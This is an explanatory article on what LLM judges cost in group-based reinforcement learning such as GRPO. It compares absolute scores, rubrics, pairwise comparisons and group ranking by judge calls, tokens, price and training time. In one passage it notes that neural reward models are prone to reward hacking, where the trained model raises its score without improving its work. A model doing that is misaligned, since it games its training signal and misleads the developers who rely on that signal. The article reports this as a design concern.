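# The cost of LLM judging in group-based reinforcement learning: absolute scores, rubrics and pairwise comparisons

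## What does a group-based training step ask of a judge?

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a program or another model gives the answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Group-based methods have the model answer each prompt several times, and a reward counts as good or bad only relative to the others for the same prompt. The best known of these methods is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems, the company DeepSeek used it again for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a highly popular way to fine-tune a model.

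A short program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for an essay or medical advice, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, to score the answers. Each run of the judge costs money and takes time, and training produces many answers. The number of runs depends largely on the kind of judgment developers request.

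### One training step

At the start of a GRPO step, the current model writes G responses to each prompt in a batch, with enough randomness that the responses differ. Each response is called a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. For an agent that searches the web or calls tools, a rollout is the whole trajectory. Papers also write K or N for the group size, which varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64, *DeepSeek-R1* uses 16, and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to behave safely, uses 4.

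Each rollout then gets a reward, r₁ for the first and so on up to the G-th. GRPO turns these into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose four rollouts earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75, which leaves differences of +0.15, +0.05, +0.05 and −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.09; a quarter of that is 0.0225, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.15. The advantages come out at +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. (This uses the convention that *FairJudge* (2026) writes out, with the sum of squares divided by G. Software that divides by G − 1 gets a standard deviation of 0.173 and shrinks all four advantages by the same 13 per cent.)

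The optimiser raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in the first three responses, which have positive advantages, and lowers it for every token in the fourth, whose advantage is negative. The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger the push. GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, and a penalty term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The updated model then writes responses to a new batch of prompts, and the process repeats.

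The group mean replaces the value model used in proximal policy optimization, the older method that GRPO simplifies. The value model is about the same size as the model in training and learns to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with the group mean, which saves memory and computation. Some later systems vary the baseline slightly. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts. This multiplies the difference from the full group mean by G/(G − 1), so at the paper's group size of 32 it enlarges every advantage by about 3 per cent without changing the order.

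### Only differences within the group count

If every reward in the example is reduced by 0.4, the rollouts score 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The mean also falls by 0.4, so the differences from the mean and the standard deviation don't change, and the advantages are still +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on rewarding the reasoning that precedes an answer, proves that any amount added to all the rewards in a group cancels. A judge can therefore be equally harsh on every response, or harsh on one prompt and lenient on the next, without distorting the advantages. Leniency towards long responses does distort them, because it varies between rollouts in the same group.

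The same cancellation affects rewards that don't come from the judge. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write research reports and add one point to the judge's 0-to-1 reward whenever a rollout keeps to the required format. The point has no effect if all eight rollouts in a group earn it, but if one misses it, that rollout falls behind by as much as the judge's entire range.

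Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the differences. Four rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give the last rollout an advantage of +1.73, well above what the best rollout received in the first example. The 0.01 lead may be only noise in the judge's scores, but GRPO gives it the same advantage as it would a larger lead over three tied rollouts.

The judge's most important job is therefore to rank responses to the same prompt correctly. *GRRM* (2026), which applies GRPO to machine translation, draws this conclusion from the formula and warns that an inverted ranking updates the model in the wrong direction. If the judge in the first example had swapped the best and worst responses, the worst would have received +1.00 and the best −1.67.

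When all the rewards in a group are equal, every reward's difference from the group mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations avoid dividing zero by zero by adding a tiny constant to the denominator or, as Bhattarai and colleagues do, by setting the advantages to zero. Either way, the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, describes this problem for mathematics prompts that the model always solves. It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. With an answer checker, this wastes only the computation used to generate the discarded answers, but with a judge it also wastes the judging of those answers, and the replacements must be judged too.

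### Where an answer checker runs out

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training in which checking responses takes little compute. For mathematics problems, the model puts its final answer in a box so that a rule can find it and compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 responses each, and the paper's first model trained for 10,400 steps, which required scoring about 5.3 million responses. The developers also preferred rules because they had found that neural reward models, networks trained to output a score, are prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to raise the score without improving the work.

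The same developers had no rules for scoring responses to general prompts, so they used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on such rewards risked reward hacking. An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is usually a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, so developers can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt.

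A rule cannot grade a research report well because the report draws on many sources and can take many valid forms. As Yang and colleagues point out, matching it against a reference text will not measure its quality. Medical advice is also hard to grade because several things have to be right at once. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, work on medical and scientific questions where a response can have the facts right and still leave out something essential or mislead on a point of safety. For tool-using agents, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* relies on a judge because its training tasks have no labels for which course of action was safe.

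A judge can be useful even for mathematics problems whose final answers can be checked automatically. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) train a model on problems that include images, and show a response whose reasoning arrives at −11 but whose final box contains 10. A checker with 10 as the correct answer gives this response full marks. Their system keeps the answer checker and adds a judge to separate correct responses with good reasoning from those with bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds that judged criteria are used in a similar way elsewhere, supplementing a checker where one exists and serving in its place where none does.

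### Four ways to put the question

One prompt in Yang and colleagues' training data is a request for a research methodology on how poor sanitation services affect the livelihoods of people in low-cost housing in South Africa. It has no correct answer to look up, but a developer with eight rollouts for it could use an LLM judge to evaluate them in any of the following ways.

| Format | Sample question | What the judge returns | Responses in the call |
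|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | How good is this methodology, from 0 to 10? | One number | 1 |
| Rubric | Does this methodology justify its choice of qualitative, quantitative or mixed methods? | A score for each requirement | 1 |
| Pair | Which of these two methodologies is better? | A winner, or in some systems a tie | 2 |
| Group ranking | Put these eight methodologies in order, best first; equals may share a rank. | An order | G |

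**Absolute scoring**, also called pointwise scoring, is the simplest method. The judge scores each response without seeing the others, and that score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward.

A **rubric** is a list of R requirements, called criteria, for judging responses to a particular prompt. The sanitation prompt has seven. Three are critical, including the justification of methods in the sample question, and four are important. In the version of rubric scoring that Yang and colleagues test, each critical criterion has weight 3 and each important one has weight 2, for a total of 17. A response that fully meets six criteria and half meets the one on justification loses 1.5 points and earns 15.5/17, or 0.91. The judge can assess each criterion in a separate request (per-criterion judging) or receive the whole list at once (whole-rubric judging). Whole-rubric judging can return a score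 for every criterion, as in the system of Bhattarai and colleagues, or one overall score, as in one variant that Gunjal and colleagues try.

With **pairs**, the judge picks the better of two responses without scoring either. When it has compared every pair in the group, a rollout's reward is usually its win rate, so one that beats five of its seven rivals gets 0.71. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* counts ties as half a win and shuffles the order of the two responses in the prompt, since judges tend to favour a response for its position. Tournaments also rely on comparisons but leave most pairs uncompared. The judge sees m rollouts per match and picks the winner or winners, which go on to the next round. Because the results of a single knockout depend heavily on the matchups, the whole tournament may run M times with new matchups, and each rollout collects points for its wins.

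In **group ranking**, or listwise judging, the judge compares all the responses in one request. Jia and colleagues have the judge sort the responses that passed the answer check into tiers. Each response's score is the number of responses it beats plus half the number it ties with, divided by the number of responses it is compared with.

The choice of format affects the update even when the judge's opinion of the responses stays the same. The four rollouts in the first example scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Under the ranking rule, their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under absolute scores, the two middle rollouts had small positive advantages because the fourth scored so low, and the fourth had a heavier penalty. Ranking keeps the order of the scores but discards the gaps between them. Whether that is a loss depends on how reliable those gaps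 are.

When the judge compares all pairs of responses in a group, the average win rate is always one half, however good or bad the responses are, so the reward curve no longer shows whether the model is improving. The training signal does not suffer, because GRPO subtracts the group average anyway. Yang and colleagues ignore the curve of their tournament rewards for a related reason and measure progress on a separate benchmark.

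A rubric can accompany any of these formats. Yang and colleagues gave the judge the same list of criteria whether it was scoring one response, comparing two or picking the winners of a match. The formats in their experiments differ in what the judge must return and how many responses it sees.

This section counts a judge's work in two units. A **judge call** is one request to the judging model, whatever the request contains. A **reading** is one response placed in one call. An absolute score takes one call and one reading. Comparing two responses takes one call and two readings, and ranking eight responses takes one call and eight readings. Scoring one response on seven criteria separately takes seven calls and seven readings of the same text. The difference between calls and readings matters when responses are long, and Yang and colleagues allow up to 18,000 tokens per response.

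### What recurs at every step

A person or a model has to write a rubric for each prompt, but usually only once. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five to seven criteria for every prompt before training began and kept them fixed throughout. Gunjal and colleagues also had OpenAI models write the criteria, with 7 to 20 per prompt for about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones.

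Judgments can't be reused in the same way, because the model changes with each update and writes new responses. Old scores apply to responses that will probably never appear again. Bhattarai and colleagues therefore used a model with 120 billion parameters to write the questions and rubrics in advance, and a smaller one with 20 billion to judge responses during training. Their dataset has about 70,000 training questions. With 32 responses per question and one call per response, each rubric is used in 32 calls every time its question comes up, and a single pass through the dataset takes about 2.2 million calls. One training step covers 64 prompts and needs 2,048 calls. Even with 32 judge workers running in parallel, these calls took up most of the elapsed time.

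## How many judge calls does each reward design need?

Bhattarai and colleagues make 2,048 judge calls in each training step, even though they use only one call per response to score the whole rubric. In other designs, the number of calls depends on the group size G, the number of criteria R, or both.

### Counting for one group

Absolute scoring takes G judge calls and G readings for a group of G responses, and so does judging each response against the whole rubric in one call. Judging each of the rubric's R criteria in a separate call takes GR calls and GR readings.

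Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that both practices exist, and they ran three LLM judges each way on 1,021 texts, among them learner essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Whole-rubric judging took 1,021 requests and per-criterion judging took 5,003, or 4.9 times as many, because the average text had 4.9 criteria. (The bill was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high.)

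A judge can also score a few criteria per call. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies how well training withstands a judge's mistakes, uses three criteria per call. A rubric with seven criteria then needs three calls per response, so a group of eight responses needs 24 calls, compared with 8 if the judge scores the whole rubric at once and 56 if it scores each criterion separately.

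Pairwise comparison matches each of the G responses with the G − 1 others. The product G(G − 1) counts every pair twice, so the number of judge calls is G(G − 1)/2, or 28 for a group of eight. Each call includes two responses, so the total number of readings is G(G − 1), or 56 for a group of eight, with each response read seven times.

Many developers have the judge compare each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, to counter position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) averages the two outputs. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents for travel planning and research, adds the scores from the two orders. Using both orders doubles the calls and readings, so comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 56 calls and 112 readings. The doubling is easy to miss in *ArenaRL* because its cost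 table counts comparisons, and each of the 28 comparisons for a group of eight takes two calls.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* shuffles the order of the responses at random, which adds no calls. A developer could also fix the orders in advance so that each response comes first in about half of its comparisons. A general preference for the first response would then help all of them about equally. With either method, the judge may still pick whichever response it saw first when a pair is close.

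The basic design that needs the most judge calls compares every pair separately on every criterion, which multiplies the number of pairwise calls by R, the number of criteria. The last four columns of the table give the number of calls and then the number of readings for a rubric of seven criteria.

| Design | Calls | Readings | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score or whole rubric | G | G | 4 / 4 | 8 / 8 | 16 / 16 | 32 / 32 |
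| Per criterion | GR | GR | 28 / 28 | 56 / 56 | 112 / 112 | 224 / 224 |
| All pairs, one order | G(G − 1)/2 | G(G − 1) | 6 / 12 | 28 / 56 | 120 / 240 | 496 / 992 |
| All pairs, both orders | G(G − 1) | 2G(G − 1) | 12 / 24 | 56 / 112 | 240 / 480 | 992 / 1,984 |
| All pairs, per criterion, one order | RG(G − 1)/2 | RG(G − 1) | 42 / 84 | 196 / 392 | 840 / 1,680 | 3,472 / 6,944 |

Dividing each formula by G gives the number of calls per response, which is 1 for whole-rubric judging, R for per-criterion judging and (G − 1)/2 for comparing all pairs in one order. Only the pairwise figure grows with group size, from 3.5 calls per response in a group of 8 to 7.5 in a group of 16. Tournaments, group ranking and comparisons with a single reference response can all use fewer calls than comparing every pair.

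### When all pairs take fewer calls than a rubric

*IRPM* (2026), which trains a judge to score responses one at a time, describes the computation for its own method as O(n), meaning it grows in proportion to the number of responses n. It describes pairwise methods as O(n²), meaning the computation grows with the square of n. The conference summary of *IRPM* gives the example of 100 candidate answers, which can require nearly 5,000 comparisons (4,950 if every pair is compared once). Zhang and colleagues call this quadratic growth intractable for online training and compare every pair mainly as a standard for checking tournaments that need fewer comparisons.

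The notation describes growth and leaves out constant factors. This matters little when the alternative is a judge that scores each response in one call, because comparing all pairs then takes more calls for any group with more than three members. But scoring each criterion separately multiplies the number of calls by R, and in published training runs R is often about as large as G.

Suppose the judge sees the whole rubric while it compares two responses. All pairs need fewer calls than per-criterion scoring when

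G(G − 1)/2 < GR, which simplifies to G < 2R + 1.

With seven criteria, pairs need fewer calls in groups of up to 14 (91 against 98 at that size). The two designs tie at 15, with 105 calls each, and from 16 onwards pairs need more. For readings the condition is stricter:

G(G − 1) < GR, which simplifies to G < R + 1.

Pairs then have the advantage only up to a group of seven. At eight both designs take 56 readings.

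In groups of 9 to 14, pairwise comparison therefore needs fewer calls, but the judge reads more text. Which design costs less depends on how much of the cost comes from the responses and how much from the rest of each call. The designs can also differ in how much text the judge reads per response. Zhang and colleagues show the pairwise judge an agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, but their absolute-scoring baselines cover only the answer.

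Judging each pair in both orders lowers both thresholds. Pairwise comparison then needs fewer calls than per-criterion scoring only when G is below R + 1, and fewer readings only when G is below R/2 + 1. With seven criteria, it needs fewer calls in groups of up to seven and fewer readings in groups of up to four. Comparing pairs on one criterion at a time never saves calls or readings over per-criterion scoring in groups of more than three.

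Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific training uses rubrics that average 7.5 criteria and groups of 16 responses, so scoring each criterion separately takes 16 × 7.5 = 120 calls per group on average. Comparing all pairs would take exactly as many calls, but 240 readings, because each call covers two responses. Another of their variants applies the same four general criteria to every prompt, such as being concise and free of factual errors, and needs only 64 calls per group. Comparing all pairs would take almost twice as many.

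Pairwise comparisons lose much of their advantage over a rubric when the judge receives several criteria per call. At three criteria per call, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a seven-criterion rubric takes three calls per response, so pairwise comparisons need fewer calls only in groups of six or fewer responses.

Group size matters just as much. For the 100 candidates in the *IRPM* example, comparing all pairs would take fewer calls than a rubric only if the rubric had at least 50 criteria. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, all pairs would take 2,016 calls, or 31.5 per response. "Intractable" may be a fair description for groups this large. But Zhang and colleagues compared their tournament designs in groups of eight, and they also trained a model using all pairs in both orders for comparison. That takes 56 calls per group, the same as scoring each response on seven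 criteria one by one.

Pairwise comparison therefore takes more judge calls than whole-rubric scoring, but often fewer than per-criterion scoring at the group sizes in common use. In a group of eight responses with seven criteria, per-criterion scoring returns 56 separate scores that a developer can inspect and weight, whereas comparing all pairs in one order returns only the winner of each of the 28 pairs.

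### The call count in *Tournament-GRPO*

Yang and colleagues omit the factor of R when they compare the number of judge calls in *Tournament-GRPO*. For groups of eight, they count 8 calls per prompt for absolute scoring and 28 for comparing all pairs, which is 3.5 times as many.

The absolute-scoring figure covers five baselines. In two of them, the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one overall score, which does take 8 calls. In the other three, the judge scores each criterion separately and a formula combines the scores. The judge prompt for these three, printed in the appendix, says to score the response against "exactly ONE rubric only", meaning one criterion. With five to seven criteria per response, a group of eight needs between 8 × 5 = 40 and 8 × 7 = 56 calls.

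Comparing all pairs takes 28 calls, which is 30 to 50 per cent fewer than these three baselines need. The judge receives the full rubric and sees each pair in only one order, so each pair needs only one call. The five absolute baselines average an implied 27.2 calls with five criteria and 36.8 with seven, so on average absolute scoring takes about as many calls as comparing all pairs, or more.

The paper's formulas match the higher count. Yang and colleagues give the cost of absolute scoring as O(K)/O(KR), where K is the group size, and explain that O(KR) applies to scoring by criterion. Only the figure of 8 leaves out R, and unless the training code departed from the printed prompt, that figure is right for only two of the five baselines.

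Running times don't establish whether the absolute baselines made few judge calls, because time in these runs depended on more than the number of calls. The absolute baselines took 11.48 hours on average and all pairs took 88.59, but training with a single knockout tournament took 59.65 hours with only 7 calls per prompt.

The correction applies to the number of calls. Pairwise judging compares less favourably on readings, the number of times the judge reads a response. Comparing all pairs of eight responses takes 56 readings, while the per-criterion baselines take 40 with five criteria, 48 with six and 56 with seven.

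### Repeated votes and several judges

A judge can answer the same question differently on a second try. When Rao and Callison-Burch resent identical whole-rubric requests, 7 to 14 per cent of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. A developer can reduce this noise by averaging several answers from one judge or by asking several judges.

Having J judges vote V times each multiplies every count in the table by JV. For a group of eight, three votes per response, each on the whole rubric, take 24 calls and 24 readings, which is still fewer than the 28 calls needed to compare every pair once. Three judges who each compare all pairs in both orders need 168 calls and 336 readings.

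Comparing every pair in a group of G responses once, in one order, requires the judge to read each response G − 1 times. With the same number of readings, a developer could collect G − 1 separate whole-rubric scores for each response, or seven in a group of eight. With the same number of judge calls, the developer could collect (G − 1)/2 scores per response, an average of 3.5 in a group of eight.

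Averaging over a judge's possible scores gives some of the benefit of voting without extra calls. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and Wang and colleagues use those probabilities to compute the average. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the result is 7.4 instead of 7. Across four judges, two datasets and several formats, averaging was more accurate than taking the most likely judgment at picking the better response in 92 of 120 cases. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

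### Counting over a training run

The total number of judge calls in a run is the number per group multiplied by the number of prompts per step and the number of steps. For example, a run of 500 steps with 32 prompts per step has 16,000 groups, here with eight responses per group and seven criteria per rubric.

| Design | Calls in the run | Readings in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score or whole rubric | 128,000 | 128,000 |
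| All pairs, one order | 448,000 | 896,000 |
| Per criterion | 896,000 | 896,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 896,000 | 1,792,000 |
| All pairs, per criterion, one order | 3,136,000 | 6,272,000 |

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, uses a realistic size of 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Some of its smaller experiments last 500 steps, and its main run lasts 4,000. At this size, a 4,000-step run would need about 1.0 million judge calls for whole-rubric scoring, 3.6 million for comparing all pairs in one order, and 7.2 million for per-criterion judging.

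*DR Tulu* scores each criterion separately, and its rubrics can be longer than seven items. The rubric-writing instructions ask for at least five critical requirements per prompt, and training can add up to five more as the model's responses change. With ten criteria, each step would take 2,560 calls. The developers also turned off a separate citation reward after 650 steps because it had stopped helping and its many calls were slowing training badly.

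*RubricEM* (2026) trains a similar research agent, again with 32 questions per step and eight responses to each, but its judge returns all the scores for a response in one call. That makes 256 scoring calls per step. The judge also writes a new rubric for each question at every step, which adds 32 calls, for a total of 288. Training the reported model for 1,400 steps therefore takes about 403,000 calls.

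Shorter runs can need more calls than this if their batches are large. Gunjal and colleagues train for only 300 steps, with a batch size of 96. If the batch size counts prompts, each step produces 1,536 responses. The whole run then takes about 461,000 calls at one per response, or 3.5 million at one per criterion.

Retrying failed requests adds a little to any of these totals, and each failure loses more judgments when a call covers more criteria. One judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested failed on 9 of its 5,003 per-criterion requests, losing 9 judgments, and on 5 of its 1,021 whole-rubric requests, losing 24. In training, a failed whole-rubric call leaves a response with no judged reward until the system tries again.

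Group size also affects how many judge calls pairwise comparison needs, even when the total number of responses stays the same. The 500-step run produces 256 responses per step, which takes 128,000 calls with whole-rubric scoring and 896,000 with per-criterion judging, however the responses are grouped. Comparing all pairs in one order takes 448,000 calls with 32 groups of eight. It would take 192,000 with 64 groups of four and 960,000 with 16 groups of 16, which is more than per-criterion judging.

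## What does a judge call cost in tokens, money and time?

Two judging designs with the same number of calls can use very different amounts of tokens and time. A call that ranks eight responses contains far more text than a call that checks one response against one criterion, and a judge may answer with a single number or with several hundred words of reasoning. The time also depends on which calls can run at once and which have to wait for others.

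### Tokens for one group

Providers of hosted models charge one price for input tokens, which the judge reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. For any design,

input tokens = C × P + N × L

output tokens = C × O

C is the number of calls and N is the number of readings. P is the combined length of the instructions, the original prompt and the criteria in a call. L is the average length of a response, and O is the average output per call.

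For a group of eight 1,000-token responses, with a rubric of seven criteria and 600 tokens of other text in every call, whole-rubric scoring uses 8 × (600 + 1,000) = 12,800 input tokens. Per-criterion judging uses 56 × (600 + 1,000) = 89,600. Comparing all pairs in one order uses 28 × (600 + 2,000) = 72,800, and ranking the whole group in one call uses 600 + 8,000 = 8,600. Ranking needs the least input because it sends the 600 tokens of other text once for the whole group instead of once per response.

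These figures slightly overstate the input for per-criterion judging, since each of those calls needs only one criterion. If the seven criteria take 50 tokens each, a per-criterion call has 300 tokens of other text instead of 600. The total then falls to 72,800, the same as for all pairs.

As responses get longer, the instructions make up a smaller share of the input tokens. With 10,000 tokens per response and 600 tokens of other text in each call, per-criterion judging uses 593,600 input tokens and comparing all pairs uses 576,800. Per-criterion judging makes twice as many calls, but the difference is under 3 per cent because both designs include a response in the judge's input 56 times.

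### What the judge writes

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, partly because a model can process its input tokens together but has to write its output one token at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The bills for Luna work out to $0.20 per million input tokens and about $1.20 per million output tokens.

The table applies those prices to the example, with 1,000-token responses and 600 tokens of other text per call. The judge is assumed to write 150 tokens for each criterion it scores and each pair it compares, and 150 tokens per response when it gives one overall score or ranks the group. The last column gives the cost of a run with 16,000 groups (500 steps with 32 prompts per step).

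| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per group | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ranking | 1 | 8,600 | 1,200 | 0.32 cents | $51 |
| Whole rubric, one overall score | 8 | 12,800 | 1,200 | 0.40 cents | $64 |
| Whole rubric, a score per criterion | 8 | 12,800 | 8,400 | 1.26 cents | $202 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 72,800 | 4,200 | 1.96 cents | $314 |
| Per criterion | 56 | 89,600 | 8,400 | 2.80 cents | $448 |

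One ranking call costs about six times as much as one per-criterion call. Per-criterion judging takes seven times as many calls and seven times as much input as whole-rubric judging, but it costs only 2.2 times as much when both return a score for each criterion. This is because output makes up most of the cost of whole-rubric judging, and splitting the rubric into separate calls does not increase the total output.

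This depends on the judge writing a fair amount, and some judges write almost nothing. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which trains models on medical and science questions, each judge request produces six output tokens. Yang and colleagues also tell their judge to return only a score or a winner. When judge outputs are this short, input accounts for nearly the whole bill, and per-criterion judging costs close to seven times as much as whole-rubric judging in the example. Long responses also raise the ratio, which goes from 2.2 to 4.8 at 10,000 tokens per response and 150 tokens per criterion.

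### The same judges in both rubric modes

In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, judging one criterion per call took 4.9 times as many requests as judging a whole rubric per call, but cost only about 1.8 times as much. The cost was $1.84 versus $1.01 with Luna (1.82 times) and $20.59 versus $11.52 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (1.79 times).

The third judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost $4.18 for the per-criterion requests and $3.40 for the whole-rubric ones, a ratio of only 1.23. The ratio is probably this low partly because OpenRouter, the service that passed the requests on to companies running the model, used a different mix of companies for the two modes. It charged 1.34 times DeepSeek's list price for the per-criterion requests and 1.70 times for the whole-rubric ones. At list prices the ratio would have been 1.56.

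Rao and Callison-Burch think output is the main reason that judging a whole rubric in one request reduces cost by less than it reduces the number of requests. The judge has to produce output for every criterion either way, and output made up 56 to 79 per cent of the cost of per-criterion judging. Switching to whole rubrics cut input tokens to about a third, but it cut output tokens by only 29 to 34 per cent, and that reduction came mostly from the judges reasoning less. Each whole-rubric request also had about 1.6 times the input of a per-criterion request.

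Scoring each criterion in a separate call cost more than scoring the whole rubric in one call. The cost gap grew with the number of criteria, but much more slowly than the gap in requests. With Gemini as the judge, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on medical chatbot replies with two criteria each. On dialogues with ten criteria each, separate calls took ten times as many requests and cost 2.47 times as much.

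The texts in this comparison were short, and the judges reasoned about and explained every verdict. The gap should be larger when a model is trained to write long reports and the judge returns only numbers.

### Prompt caching

Prompt caching narrows the cost gap between per-criterion and whole-rubric judging. When a request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, a provider can reuse the stored result of processing them and charge less for them. Based on Luna's bills, cached tokens cost about $0.02 per million, a tenth of the normal input price. Its provider served 80 per cent of the per-criterion input from the cache and 72 per cent of the whole-rubric input.

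Without this discount, per-criterion judging with Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as whole-rubric judging, instead of 1.82 times. For DeepSeek at list prices, the ratio would have been 1.83 instead of 1.56. Gemini's ratio was 1.79, close to Luna's 1.82, with no cached tokens reported in either mode, so caching explains less than output does.

Only the opening of a request can come from the cache. The requests in this comparison contained long instructions, then the criterion, then the text to be judged. Requests that judged the same text on different criteria stopped matching at the criterion, so the text was billed at full price in almost every request to Luna.

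A developer could put the criterion last in the prompt, so that all seven calls for a response begin with the same text. In the example, this would lower the cost of per-criterion judging from 2.80 cents per group to about 1.5 cents, close to the 1.26 cents for whole rubrics. The shared text must be cached from the first call before the other six arrive, so sending all seven at once may lose the saving. Pairwise comparisons gain less from caching because only the first of the two responses can be part of the shared text.

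### Bills from training runs

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Autorubric* that judging cost about $12 in total for 50 training steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to follow complex instructions, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The 321 training prompts had an average of 7.44 criteria each. Each step covered 32 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so the run produced 12,800 responses, and judging cost roughly a tenth of a cent per response. At that rate, judging for a 500-step run would cost about $120.

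The $12 cost looks low for per-criterion judging, the default in their software. One call per criterion would make about 95,000 calls. The responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, so the judge would have read about 95 million tokens of responses, not counting instructions. At $0.75 per million input tokens, the price implied by the bills for the newer Gemini model in the two-mode comparison, those tokens would cost about $71. Reading each response once would cost about $10. A lower price for the older model or prompt caching could explain some of the difference, but $12 is not a safe basis for budgeting a larger run with a call for every criterion.

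Developers who run the judge on their own hardware pay for GPU time instead of tokens, including time when the judge is idle. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) compares a 72-billion-parameter judge with a much cheaper reward that uses a small model to measure how similar two texts are. The run with the judge took 27 per cent longer (132 hours instead of 104). The judge also needed a second GPU to itself, so the GPU-hours rose from 104 to 264 and the estimated cost from $85 to $216.

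In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a judge assesses each round of an agent's searches. Adding the judge lengthened training from 8.8 to 11.7 hours, which the paper describes as a moderate increase of about 33 per cent. The number of GPUs also rose from four to five, so GPU-hours increased by 66 per cent, from 35.2 to 58.5.

*PAIR* (2026), which proposes a cheaper substitute for judges, estimates that judging every step of an agent's work would take 107 GPU-hours in a run of 500 training steps with 32 prompts each and eight rollouts per prompt. That covers about 770,000 judgments, at half a second of GPU time each. At the same rate, the 128,000 calls for whole-rubric scoring of such a run would take about 18 GPU-hours, and the 896,000 calls for per-criterion judging would take about 124. Long responses or a judge that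 reasons at length would take more time.

The judge is often larger than the model it helps train. Yang and colleagues train a 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter judge. According to *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026), judges that reason before scoring add a third stage to training, alongside generating responses and updating the model, and this stage needs substantial GPU resources.

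### Calls that have to wait

When a system judges every response before it updates the model, the time spent judging depends on how many calls can run at once. With absolute scores, per-criterion scores or comparisons of all pairs, no call depends on another call's result, so the system can send them all together. In a knockout tournament, the judge can't compare two winners until it has picked them. Eight responses need a round of four matches, then a round of two, then a final. Several tournaments for the same group can run at the same time.

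Yang and colleagues train on 16 prompts per step, with eight rollouts for each. Comparing all pairs takes 448 calls per step, while running one knockout per prompt takes 112, in rounds of 64, 32 and 16. If every call takes five seconds and the judge's servers can handle all 448 at once, comparing all pairs takes five seconds and the knockout takes 15. If the servers can handle only 64 at a time, comparing all pairs takes 35 seconds, while the knockout still takes 15. Waiting between rounds therefore matters most when the judge has spare capacity.

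Calls also vary in how long they take, and the update can't begin until the last one has finished. In a tournament, every round has to wait for its slowest match. In the whole-rubric runs of Rao and Callison-Burch, Luna typically took 4 to 7 seconds per text, depending on the dataset. DeepSeek typically took 7 to 30 seconds, but on a set of learner essays one text in ten took more than two minutes.

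### The timings in *Tournament-GRPO*

The training times that Yang and colleagues report show that the number of judge calls can be a poor guide to elapsed time. The row for absolute scoring averages the paper's five baselines and uses the corrected count of 27 to 37 calls instead of 8.

| Reward design | Calls per group | Readings per group | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 27 to 37 | 27 to 37 | 11.48 hours |
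| 1 tournament | 7 | 14 | 59.65 hours |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 28 | 62.91 hours |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 42 | 67.77 hours |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 56 | 73.05 hours |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 88.59 hours |

A run with one tournament took five times as long as absolute scoring, even though it made fewer calls and fewer readings. The number of calls can't explain the extra time, whether absolute scoring made 8 calls or 37.

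Across the tournament runs, each additional tournament adds seven calls and 3.3 to 5.3 hours, about 4.5 on average. Extrapolating to zero tournaments leaves about 55 hours, nearly five times the total training time with absolute scoring, so something other than the amount of judging must have made the comparison runs slow.

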